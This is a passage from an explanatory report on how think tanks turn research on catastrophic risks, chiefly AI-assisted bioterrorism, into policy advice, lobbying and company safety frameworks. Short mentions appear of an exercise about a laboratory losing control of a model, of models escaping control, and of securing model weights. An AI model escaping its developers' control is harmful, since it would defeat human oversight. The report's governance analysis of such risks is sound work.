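It also can't show whether any existing AI system has reached the assumed threshold. That takes a trial, and Righetti was a senior author on one that came close to the specification. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). If AI had added ten percentage points to the internet group's rate,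 about thirteen of the 77 would have finished. The participants were mostly undergraduates and had eight weeks, whereas Righetti's threshold specifies graduates and three months. Even so, the result suggests that mid-2025 models were well short of the threshold.

Computer-based tests gave very different results. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A policymaker who saw only that result might think the threshold had already been passed. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) is mainly about the gap between such tests and an estimate of real-world risk.

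The laboratory result is also becoming dated. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. GovAI also reports from its forecasting work that AI had already passed capability thresholds that experts had not expected it to reach until after 2030. A rule based on a single trial could be out of date before it took effect. A sensible option would specify what result triggers action and when the next test is due.

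### Power and budget

An option also needs someone with the authority to carry it out. A company can put filters on its own model without waiting for a law, but it can also remove them if a competitor has none. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, no comprehensive US federal regime requires companies to undergo review before release or outside audits, or lets an agency stop a release. Screening synthetic DNA orders could hinder an attacker whichever AI model they used, but the rules on screening cover federally funded research and do not bind every private supplier.

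*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, avoids part of this problem. It proposes that the federal government require an independent test of biological capabilities for any AI model it buys or uses. Developers who submit their models and fix the problems would get some protection from lawsuits. This is much closer to a policy option than Righetti's estimate, because it names an action and a way to influence developers, the government's power as a customer. That power does not extend to a company that never sells to the government, and the protection from lawsuits would probably need legislation. A broader law could cover every developer but would take longer and face more opposition.

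Righetti's figures could help to compare these routes. A purchasing rule that reached most of the leading companies next year might prevent more expected deaths than a comprehensive law that took five years to pass. To compare them, an analyst would need to estimate how many developers each route covers and how well each test works, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty as fully as those for the risk itself. The analyst would also need to include the cost of the testing and identify which department would pay for it.

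### Starting from what officials want

Other analysts do not use a central probability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 and described it in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*. Senior leaders had to respond to a fictional pandemic that killed 60 million people, caused by a virus that extremists had engineered with AI. The organisers drew practical recommendations from what happened. An exercise like this can show leaders where their own plans fail, which an expected death toll cannot. But the fictional toll is 24 times the one Righetti assumes for an average epidemic, and participants did not need to consider how likely it was.

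GCRI starts from the decision-maker's values instead of its own. Its staff warn that proposals that work in theory can fail when their designers ignore practical constraints. They also think a large risk nobody can do anything about deserves less attention than a smaller one that somebody can reduce.

Baum (2015) argues for starting from officials' values in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*. The far-future argument is that preventing a catastrophe matters enormously because civilisation might otherwise last for millions of years. Baum accepts this argument but points out that many people do not. In one study Baum cites, people discounted lives saved in twenty years at 25% a year and lives saved in a hundred years at 8%. Compounded, those rates make one life saved today worth about 87 lives saved in twenty years, or 2,200 in a century. At rates close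 to these, people a million years from now count for almost nothing. Baum admits that none of the available studies tested the far-future argument directly.

So Baum looked for other reasons to take the same actions. Almost all the catastrophes on Baum's list could happen soon, which gives people who care only about themselves and their children a reason to prevent them. Many measures also have benefits unrelated to catastrophe. Better public health, for example, prepares a country for an extreme pandemic and also reduces ordinary illness. Officials can also build measures into work they already do, as when a town includes storm surge protection in its normal planning. Baum argues that such reasons can justify most of the useful actions, and that these would address most of the total risk.

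Righetti's estimate passes this test. It counts only present-day deaths and prices them as the US government does, so a budget officer with no interest in the far future could use it.

Baum also lists costly measures that may make sense only to someone who accepts the far-future argument, such as aggressive quarantine, giving up a dangerous technology, or building advanced refuges where some people could survive. Baum would usually start with cheaper measures but does not claim they are enough.

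GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sepasspour, 2023) applies similar thinking to how governments are organised. Rumtin Sepasspour had worked in the Australian prime minister's department and later co-founded Global Shield, which advocates this approach. Emergency planners already use "all-hazards" plans because floods, fires and earthquakes call for many of the same responses. Sepasspour extends the idea to global catastrophes with two kinds of policy. Overarching policies address the risks as a set, for example through a national risk assessment or a common warning system. Cross-cutting policies address something that several catastrophes would affect, such as infrastructure or health care. *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (Sepasspour, 2023) adds that the threats share causes, including geopolitical competition and technological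 progress.

An all-hazards policy is attractive to a government that cannot tell which catastrophe will come, and it needs no estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. But a policy that covers every risk can easily end up with no one responsible for it. Sepasspour recommends that policymakers develop all-hazards policies with the help of experts, and that funders and advocates support the research. These recommendations are addressed to whole classes of people. Before a minister could adopt one, someone would have to turn it into a specific measure, such as a duty on a particular department to publish an assessment every two years, with staff to write it. CLTR's 2021 report *Future Proof*, by contrast, addressed its proposals to the British government.

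It is also hard to show how much a general measure achieves. Baum and Barrett have proposed an integrated assessment that would cover all the risks, and the opportunities to reduce them, in one study. A government could then compare a food reserve with a filter on AI models, but the assessment would need estimates like Righetti's for every danger, including several with worse evidence.

### What gets lost on the way

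Critics can reasonably object that translation makes research look more certain than it is, or trims it to what politicians will accept.

Righetti's own estimate supports the charge about certainty. The executive summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a range with each main estimate. The abstract, which also appears on the paper's web page and in GovAI's annual report, gives 0.15%, 1.0%, 12,000 deaths and about $100 billion without ranges. It mentions that the forecasts had "high uncertainty", but few readers would guess that the 1.0% has a range of 0.15% to 13%. The bottom of that range is the same as the central estimate for today's risk. This does not mean that AI might add nothing, because an assumption that lowers one figure, such as a smaller number of willing attackers, usually lowers the other too. Righetti estimates the increase at about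 one percentage point, with a range of 0.1 to 10.

That last range would have fit in the abstract. The uncertainty disappeared when someone shortened the text after the translation was complete, and an editor could restore it in a dozen words. A think tank can also tell an official which decisions stay the same across the whole range, such as the decision about the $1 billion safeguard.

A harder problem is that the range itself may be wrong. Righetti notes that the scholars Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions, and that specialists in terrorism risk often advise against relying on numbers alone. But officials have to decide even without an estimate, and leaving AI models unregulated is also a decision, based on an unstated guess about the risk. Righetti published the risk model as an online calculator, so a critic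 who thinks the number of willing attackers is ten times too high can change it and see how the result changes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar procedure, in which analysts estimate the risk without AI, ask experts how test results would change each part of it, and carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. Such procedures make errors easier to find, though they do not prevent them.

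The charge of political trimming applies most obviously to GCRI's approach. An analyst who looks only for measures that officials already have reason to want will leave out those that demand a sacrifice, however effective they are. One reply is that giving officials a different reason for a measure doesn't change the research findings. That holds as long as the measures that demand a sacrifice stay on the list, with the reasons for and against them. Otherwise, officials have no way of knowing that the analyst removed them.

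A summary number can also leave out part of a finding. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic stops at 10 million, half the 20 million excess deaths Righetti attributes to Covid-19. Most of the historical estimates Righetti compared put the average at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but at 0.4 million to 1.1 million when Righetti excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. More than half of the average may therefore come from disasters far larger than any in living memory. Such disasters make the subject a global catastrophic risk, but an expected toll of 14,000 deaths a year does not show them. An analyst could report the chance of such an epidemic separately, alongside the expected deaths, and let the official decide how much extra weight to give it.

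## How do think tanks reach legislators and officials?

A policy option has no effect until someone with the power to adopt it hears about it. Sometimes legislators or officials ask for advice, as when a parliamentary committee publicly calls for evidence or a ministry invites a few experts to a private meeting. Often nobody asks, and the think tank has to find an official who is willing to listen.

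CSER, the Cambridge research centre, has described in unusual detail its own attempts to reach policymakers. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, 2021), a guide for researchers, sets out six cases step by step. The cases draw on interviews with six CSER experts and one broker who connects scientists with policymakers. The rest of the guide draws on a survey of nine CSER experts, a focus group with 26, and an interview with one policymaker, who also had an affiliation with CSER. The guide is good evidence of what researchers did but weak evidence of what officials thought of it, because almost all its sources are the centre's own staff and the centre regards all six cases as successes.

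### Written evidence and consultations

Written evidence is the easiest channel to use because anyone can reply to a public call. When the House of Lords called for evidence on AI, CSER researchers wrote their reply in a shared Google document. They collected established and new findings as bullet points, drew a diagram of how the topics related, and cut this down to a short paper. If the Lords sent further questions, the team member who knew the subject best drafted an answer and the co-authors approved it. Rios Rojas and colleagues recommend reusing the material for workshops and newspaper articles.

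Ministries hold similar consultations. In September 2021, eight CSER researchers replied to a call for evidence from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government and was preparing a national resilience strategy (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, 2021). The government had published its broad review of security and foreign policy that March, so the researchers knew roughly what ministers wanted before the strategy was written.

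Some of these opportunities recur, so think tanks can prepare their research in advance. For example, an American law that took effect on 1 January 2021 calls for regular updates to the national plan for AI research, and GCRI sent recommendations to the White House science office for one of those updates.

The weakness of this channel is that the government chooses the questions, so a researcher worried about a danger the call does not mention may have nowhere to raise it. Officials also have no duty to act on what they receive, and Rios Rojas and colleagues list unused advice among the disadvantages of policy work. But Parliament publishes the evidence its committees receive, so rival experts can find mistakes in it and journalists can quote it.

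### Oral testimony

A committee that wants to question someone usually invites them to a hearing, where they give a short statement and then answer questions on the record. Hearings are most useful when the committee is about to write its recommendations or amend a bill, because members can test an argument immediately and ask what the witness would change.

At a hearing, the members control the time and the questions, and they may have invited a witness mainly to support a view they already hold. Striking testimony can also achieve little, as when Sagan testified on nuclear winter and American nuclear strategy did not change.

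A careless answer can do lasting damage because it stays on the record. Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers to rehearse likely questions, and to say clearly when a number is an estimate so that officials do not mistake it for the result of a quantitative analysis. Righetti's figure of 12,000 expected deaths would be easy to misquote this way, so a witness with ten seconds to answer should probably give the range first.

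### Private briefings

A private briefing can start with an invitation, a proposal from the researchers, or an introduction from a mutual contact. CSER researchers contributed in this way to a Cabinet Office assessment of emerging threats. Rios Rojas and colleagues suggest getting help from an organisation such as Alpenglow, which teaches researchers how the process works and introduces them to officials. The researchers settle the agenda beforehand, present their recommendations from a script, and back up their answers with evidence. Afterwards they can ask for the "action notes", a list of what the officials have decided to do, since they may otherwise never learn whether the meeting led to anything.

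Briefings are probably most useful early, while officials are still working out what the problem is and can admit in private that they don't know. CSER's guide recommends approaching political advisers for short-term advocacy and civil servants for long-term advocacy, and starting with a few members of parliament (MPs) instead of many. A researcher who asks for more spending on one thing could also suggest where to spend less, which makes the request more useful to a finance ministry.

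Some of the advice is more political. The guide's checklist includes showing politicians that a recommendation will not lose them votes, and how it will affect their legacy. This is realistic, but it may tempt researchers to leave out whatever would lose votes. The CSER team evidently saw the danger, because its interviewers asked colleagues whether they had chosen to "specifically omit controversial information (such as data, uncertainty, technicalities)". The guide does not report the answers. Such an omission is hard to detect in a private meeting, where nobody with the opposite view is present.

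Think tanks can also hire someone who already knows how the government works. GCRI hired Jared Brown to lead its contacts with the American government. Brown came from the Congressional Research Service and had worked there on emergency management and homeland security.

### Closed workshops

A workshop brings several parties together and often leads to a joint report. CSER organised one around the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The researchers began with a weakness in the negotiations and asked someone who knew the process what was achievable. They then asked each party separately what it expected. At the workshop, each participant spoke for five minutes under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organisers wrote a report in several versions for different readers and submitted it to the convention's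 UN staff to circulate.

Timing mattered as much as format. The treaty's member states meet every December, but most delegations will have settled their positions by then, so Rios Rojas and colleagues advise experts to offer help around July.

GovAI used the same rule in September 2025 for a roundtable of 10 to 15 experts on Britain's place in AI diplomacy, including whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. Participants can be frank about such a subject if nobody will quote them by name. But readers of a report written under the rule cannot tell whether an objection came from a major power's representative or a graduate student.

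Workshops can also become an end in themselves. Between 2021 and 2023, more than 30 organisations took part in a CSER project to connect researchers with policymakers, which held monthly meetings for part of that time and two larger workshops. CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR* lists greater awareness, more trust, a stronger voice for the Global South and a guide among the results. It lists no policy changes, though members later worked with several UN offices and the contacts may have helped.

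### Drafting and technical help

A think tank can also offer to draft a bill. CSER researchers worked on a British bill to protect future generations. They started with a briefing paper and a database of parliamentarians' interests and history. They looked for allies through their contacts and events, and brought in people who could campaign and raise money. Parliament's staff offered templates and drafting help. Rios Rojas and colleagues call it a "UK Government Bill", but the steps they describe are those for a bill introduced by an individual parliamentarian, and such bills seldom become law unless the government makes time for them. Their account ends with presenting the bill to Parliament.

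A bill can be useful even if it fails, because its supporters have to decide who would have which duty. They can also point to it when a minister says the idea is too vague. But campaigning for a bill takes months that researchers could spend on a proposal more likely to be adopted.

CSER researchers also helped to create the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal club of MPs and peers with no power to make law. They needed ten MPs from across the parties to sign up. To find members, they used their contacts and events, sent unsolicited emails, and went to the surgeries where MPs meet constituents. A group like this helps mainly between crises, when no committee is asking about catastrophes but a few interested politicians will still attend a talk. It depends on those politicians, who can lose their seats in an election.

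Technical help for an international body tends to be slower and less visible. CSER researchers have advised the World Health Organization on foresight, meaning organised ways of looking for future problems. They reviewed the available techniques, found the relevant staff, designed a system with them and coached them through its first use. They also offered to share authorship of a publication, which gave the organisation a reason to commit. Such a system can lapse once the coaching ends, but if it lasts, it can affect many decisions that the researchers never hear about.

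### Seats on official drafting groups

After a law passes, think-tank researchers can help write the guidance on how to comply with it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice describes how they can meet those duties. GovAI reports that Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drawing up the part of the code on systemic risk.

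According to the European Commission, 13 independent experts developed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The experts published successive drafts, discussed the text in working groups and in separate workshops with AI companies, and took written comments on the third draft until 30 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). The Commission received the final version on 10 July.

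The code had been due in May. By then companies were pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, but it refused, as the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported. Because the code is voluntary, the drafters also had to write something that companies would sign. An expert who helps draft such a code has more influence over details than almost any outsider, but cannot reopen the law and has to compromise with everyone else involved.

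A GovAI researcher helped to write the code, but the process involved 13 experts and more than 1,000 contributors. The published drafts show how the text changed but not who persuaded whom, so nobody outside the process can say which sentences would have been different without GovAI. Other GovAI staff advised the Commission's research service on the scope of the Act. GovAI also advises AI companies on their safety frameworks, so it has worked with both the writers of these rules and the companies they apply to.

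### Secondments

On a secondment, a think tank temporarily lends a researcher to a government body. The government body gets skilled labour, and the researcher learns which arguments matter to officials. GovAI says it increased its secondments in 2025, with staff working part-time or full-time at bodies including Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD. Two staff members supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. Anderljung had earlier been seconded to the Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist.

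Secondments suit a ministry that has to act quickly and cannot recruit in time. In GovAI's 2025 report, Garfinkel calls expertise inside key institutions, especially government bodies, "uncomfortably scarce". A secondee can answer a question the same afternoon, whereas a consultation takes months. But the think tank loses the researcher's time and often the right to publish the work. Critics also question whose interests a secondee serves, most sharply where donors pay for staff in government.

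### Training future officials

Training is the slowest channel. GovAI's seasonal fellows spend three months on a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people in the field. Applications nearly doubled, from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI gives the number of people who took part in 2025 as 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The higher figure fits better with the plan for 2026, since GovAI describes an intake of about 100 as an increase of nearly 25%, which is true of 81 but not of 74. That would mean about one place for every 220 applications in 2025.

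About 60% of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. GovAI does not report the share working in government, which must be smaller because the 60% includes jobs at think tanks and AI companies. The figure describes earlier fellows, since most of the 2025 group had not reached the one-year mark when GovAI published it.

The figure also doesn't show how many careers the fellowship changed. Someone who beats 200 other applicants to a place would probably have found work in AI governance anyway. GovAI could learn more by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If 55% of them were also working in the field a year later, the fellowship would look much less important than if 15% were.

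Former GovAI fellows are more likely to share a vocabulary and a sense of which problems matter than opinions. They don't take instructions from GovAI, and an alumna at the AI Security Institute may disagree with everything her old supervisor wrote. Such influence would be conceptual use of research on a large scale, and it would be almost impossible to trace.

The same specialists also move between governments, think tanks and companies, which is hard to avoid in a field with so few experts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Nitarshan Rajkumar as a vice-chair alongside Anderljung. In November 2025 Rajkumar spoke at a GovAI event as a member of Anthropic's international policy staff.

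GovAI also planned a part-time course for autumn 2026 aimed at congressional and executive-branch staff. Such a course can affect decisions sooner because its students already work for decision-makers.

### Where informing becomes lobbying

CSER credited its influence to "research and lobbying activity" in a summary it submitted to Britain's national assessment of university research. Rios Rojas and colleagues reprint the summary in their guide, where they also recommend that staff discuss the difference between "science advocacy" and "lobbying", because the terms are unclear. For charities, the difference is partly a legal one.

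Many American think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, lets them lobby as long as this is not a "substantial part" of what they do (IRS). Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation in Congress, state legislatures or local councils, but not decisions by executive agencies or courts.

"Substantial" is vague, so most charities can choose to have the IRS look at their spending instead. Under the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends up to $500,000 a year on its charitable work may spend 20% of it on lobbying. Between $500,000 and $1 million, the limit is $100,000 plus 15% of the amount above $500,000. For a small think tank that spends $800,000:

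$100,000 + 15% × $300,000 = $145,000

No charity may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying under this test, however large it is.

In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* gives the detailed definitions for charities that choose the spending test. A message to a legislator or legislative employee is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. The regulation has exceptions, and its examples show how fine the distinctions can be.

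| What the charity does | Is it lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Gives a legislator a paper on a problem, with no view on any bill or proposal | No |
| Sends an agency detailed draft rules for carrying out a new law | No |
| Gives technical advice that a legislative committee requested in writing | No |
| Publishes a full and fair study that supports a bill and names undecided senators | No |
| Adds a line to that study urging readers to write to those senators | Yes |
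| Submits testimony against a pending bill on its own initiative | Yes |

A full and fair study does not count as lobbying because it qualifies as "nonpartisan analysis". Under the regulation, this means an independent and objective account with enough of the relevant facts for readers to form their own opinion. The term has little to do with political parties, and the study may still argue for one side. The think tank must not send the study only to people who already agree with it.

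The exception for technical advice applies only when the request comes from a legislative body or committee. If a senator's staffer writes to ask for more information and the think tank replies with its view on a bill, the reply would count as lobbying unless another exception covered it. A careful think tank therefore asks for a formal request before it helps with a draft.

In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* defines political activity as trying to secure or oppose a change in the law, or in the policy or decisions of any public body. That is much wider than the American definition of lobbying. For example, sending draft rules to a regulator would usually count as political activity under this guidance, but not as lobbying in the United States.

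British charities face no cap on spending for political activity, and may even put all their resources into it for a time. They can meet ministers, brief MPs on a bill and promote new legislation, provided this supports their charitable purposes and does not become the reason they exist. A charity must not support a party or candidate, and it should be open about its dealings with parties. If one party asks for comments on its draft manifesto, for example, the charity can agree and make the same offer to the other main parties.

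Charities set up for education and research also have a duty of balance. The Charity Commission has opened two cases on the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank known for its scepticism about climate policy. In the first, the foundation agreed to leave campaigning to a new non-charitable organisation, which began work in September 2014 (Charity Commission, *The Global Warming Policy Foundation*). The second case opened in May 2022 after complaints about the charity's output and funding. The regulator closed it in July 2024, after the trustees had arranged for outsiders to comment on research before publication and added links to sources with other conclusions. The trustees also planned to give up ownership of a campaigning subsidiary (Charity Commission, *Regulator concludes case into climate change think tank following changes*). An educational charity that warns about AI or pandemics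 would have to meet the same standard, however serious the danger.

Orlando Fraser, chair of the Charity Commission, wrote in *Yes, political think tanks deserve their charitable status* (2024) that the regulator expects think tanks to do open-minded research without predetermined conclusions but will rarely intervene over alleged political bias. He added that people moving between think tanks and government is not a regulatory matter.

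### Private access and public scrutiny

These rules restrict attempts to persuade officials more than they restrict contact with them. A private meeting about the general dangers of engineered viruses is not lobbying under the American tax rule, as long as nobody discusses the merits of a specific bill. Fellowships and secondments are not lobbying in themselves either. This contact may influence an official more than a formal submission would, and outsiders are less likely to know about it.

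Some of this privacy is justified. An official can admit that a national plan has a gap without the admission appearing in a newspaper. Biosecurity experts can discuss which experiment would be dangerous without publishing instructions. Both sides can also drop a bad idea before anyone has to defend it.

Fewer people can catch mistakes in advice given privately. Anyone can check Righetti's published estimate and find the errors in it. If Righetti had given the same figures in a closed briefing, officials might have used them for years. People whom a measure would burden, such as small laboratories facing a new screening rule, also can't object to advice they have never seen.

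Private access also favours organisations that can afford it. GovAI moved from Oxford to central London in April 2025, partly to be closer to the people it wants to reach. That November, the minister for AI, the prime minister's AI adviser, and staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke at its event on progress since the Bletchley summit. An institute as small as GCRI could not easily do the same, though it can still respond to a public consultation.

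Privacy is easier to defend while officials are exploring a danger than when they are choosing between policies, because the people who lose out from a policy should be able to respond. A think tank can publish its briefing after the decision is announced, with any dangerous technical detail removed. Officials can also publish records of their meetings, as the Government Office for Science did with a note of its mirror-life roundtable. A chemist who disagrees with where the experts drew the line between mirror molecules and mirror cells can now say so before anyone writes it into a regulation.

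## How do think tanks work with companies?

Companies make some of the most important decisions about catastrophic risk. The firm that trains an AI model decides what to test it for, who may use it and how well to protect it from theft, often without needing government approval. It also knows how the model behaved before release, which governments and the public may never find out. Insurers matter because they can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them.

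Think tanks' best-documented work with companies is on frontier AI safety frameworks. These are published rules that set out which dangers will lead a company to add safeguards to its most capable AI models or hold them back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and thirteen organisations had one by October 2025.

GovAI publicly criticises these frameworks and also advises companies on them in private. It reports that in 2025 companies asked for its input while writing their safety policies, and that its researchers gave feedback on frameworks. That February it also held a closed reception in Paris, where academics and research organisations discussed how to improve the frameworks. GovAI does not name the companies it advised or any passage they changed, so outsiders can only compare its published proposals with what companies later wrote.

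### Checking and reporting

Outsiders, and many of a company's own employees and directors, find it hard to know whether the company follows its safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies hire an independent reviewer to check. The reviewer would not judge the quality of the framework itself.

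Homewood and colleagues, several of them from GovAI, describe three levels of ambition for a review. In the least ambitious, one of the Big Four accounting firms looks at published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to delay anything until the result is in. That would tell the public very little. In the most ambitious, accountants and technical experts carry out a yearly review in which they also interview staff and inspect monitoring systems and code. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

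A reviewer with that much access is also a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. They recommend vetting reviewers and logging which files they open.

A second proposal is a checklist for the reports that companies publish on their models' dangerous abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found that these reports often omit basic facts about how the company ran its tests. OpenAI, for example, changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't interpret the score unless they know exactly what changed. The STREAM checklist has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, including the number of questions, the version of the model, the safeguards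 in place during testing, and the result that would have ruled the danger out. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company would show it to a body such as the AI Security Institute and print that body's statement instead.

Righetti co-wrote the STREAM checklist with others, and they consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. The checklist covers only reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM came out. Repeating the exercise on later reports could show whether they had improved, although other pressures might explain an improvement.

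### When a rival has weaker safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The reasoning is that guarding a model costs money and may not make anyone safer if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model.

Six months later, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), named six companies whose frameworks referred to rivals' models, some only implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's clause was among the more careful. It required the company to confirm the rival's position rigorously, admit the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

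The brief's main objection is that a company can rarely know enough to use such a clause properly. The company would have to establish that the rival's model was as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add no meaningful risk. Companies struggle to measure how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work even when the model is their own, and they have a commercial reason to misjudge a rival's.

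The last condition can fail even when the company has its facts right. An attacker may not know about the rival's model, or may do more damage with two models than with one. Accidents also become more likely as more people use risky models. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%. Over time, the least careful company could set the standard for everyone.

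### Signs that companies used the advice

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind suggested that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September, a month before GovAI published its brief. Private comments from GovAI might have contributed, but Williams and colleagues report the change without claiming credit for it. The new version still refers to rivals.

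Anthropic moved further from what the brief recommended. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to set demanding future safeguards, with an escape clause in case rivals had weaker ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It now promises less on its own, and will do more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 GovAI post by Williams and Freund, describes the change in detail.

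The match looks better on compliance reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to commissioning an outside review of its main procedures about once a year. But Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to such reviews before their paper was published. The paper therefore cannot have been the source of the idea, though GovAI may have helped to make it more practical.

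The strongest hint of a think tank's influence on a company comes from the spring of 2026. By mid-March, Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic required independent review of its risk reports only under narrow conditions, and had noted that it was unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet its remaining commitments. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. On 29 April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, the power to request an outside review. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) attributes the 2 April clarifications to points that "readers noted", without naming the readers, and gives no source for the later change. GovAI may have been among those readers, but so may many others, because the rewrite attracted a lot of criticism.

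Williams and Freund had also suggested that Anthropic set minimum staffing for its safety goals and require board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. Version 3.4 includes neither suggestion. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision, but the board and the trust must approve it if comparison with rivals is a major factor.

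OpenAI's documents reveal even less. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it thanked "external researchers" without naming them. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. Neither that document nor Anthropic's version 3.4 mentions GovAI, and neither company mentions STREAM. GovAI may still have had an effect, since companies do not have to list everyone who advised them, but the public evidence for it is weak.

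### IST's working groups

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, runs exercises that bring companies and officials together. In one, in April 2025, participants responded to ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a model. At another in the Rocky Mountains that July, people from industry kept looking to former officials to use AI tools decisively, and the former officials replied that industry had the expertise. Each group had apparently expected the other to lead, which is useful to learn before a real emergency.

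IST's most concrete work concerns preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. In 2024 RAND proposed five levels of security for weights, ranging from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the most determined operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach level five. IST then set up a task force of more than 100 people, including security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators, to work out what reaching it would require. By the end of 2025 the task force had a draft standard with 43 controls, covering investments that laboratories must begin now to have the option of level five by 2028 or 2029.

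The *2025 Annual Report* of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) says that IST's work inspired a tracker on Anthropic's Transparency Hub. It also quotes an unnamed laboratory leader who said that the July exercise "had a profound influence on the direction of our research". Both claims are IST's own, and the report is addressed to its supporters, who include Amazon Web Services, Meta and Microsoft.

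RAND's influence is easier to document. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic refers to RAND's fourth level by name and recommends roughly that standard to the whole industry for some of the most dangerous capabilities. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had committed to the fourth level in its old policy. Anthropic therefore still uses RAND's standard but no longer promises to meet it alone.

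### Insurers

An insurer can make safeguards a condition of cover, so customers who want cover have to adopt them. This makes insurance an attractive way for think tanks to influence companies, but there is little sign that they have made much progress with it. Rios Rojas and colleagues list Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and RSA Group, an insurer, among CSER's industry contacts, alongside OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. Companies and other industry bodies made up 18% of the organisations CSER had worked with, counting each organisation once however much work it involved. The achievements listed for industry include contributions to technology companies' strategy reports and ethics advice for start-ups. None concerns insurance, so CSER's contacts with Lloyd's show only that it had access. In 2024, GCRI had one fellow working on links with insurers, who was also working on undergraduate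 education.

Premiums can also do only so much to prevent the worst disasters. An insurer cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one that would end civilisation. Insurance is probably more useful for encouraging precautions against smaller accidents, and some of those precautions would also prevent larger ones.

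### Advice that becomes a rule

Companies can adopt a think tank's private advice within days, but they can drop it just as quickly. They have to respond to a legal requirement whatever they think of the people who proposed it, though such requirements take years to write.

OpenAI's voluntary threshold for severe harm, which Righetti used, starts at thousands of casualties. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI still uses the voluntary framework, but the threshold for legal purposes is now far lower. It must also publish material changes to the legal framework within 30 days, with its reasons.

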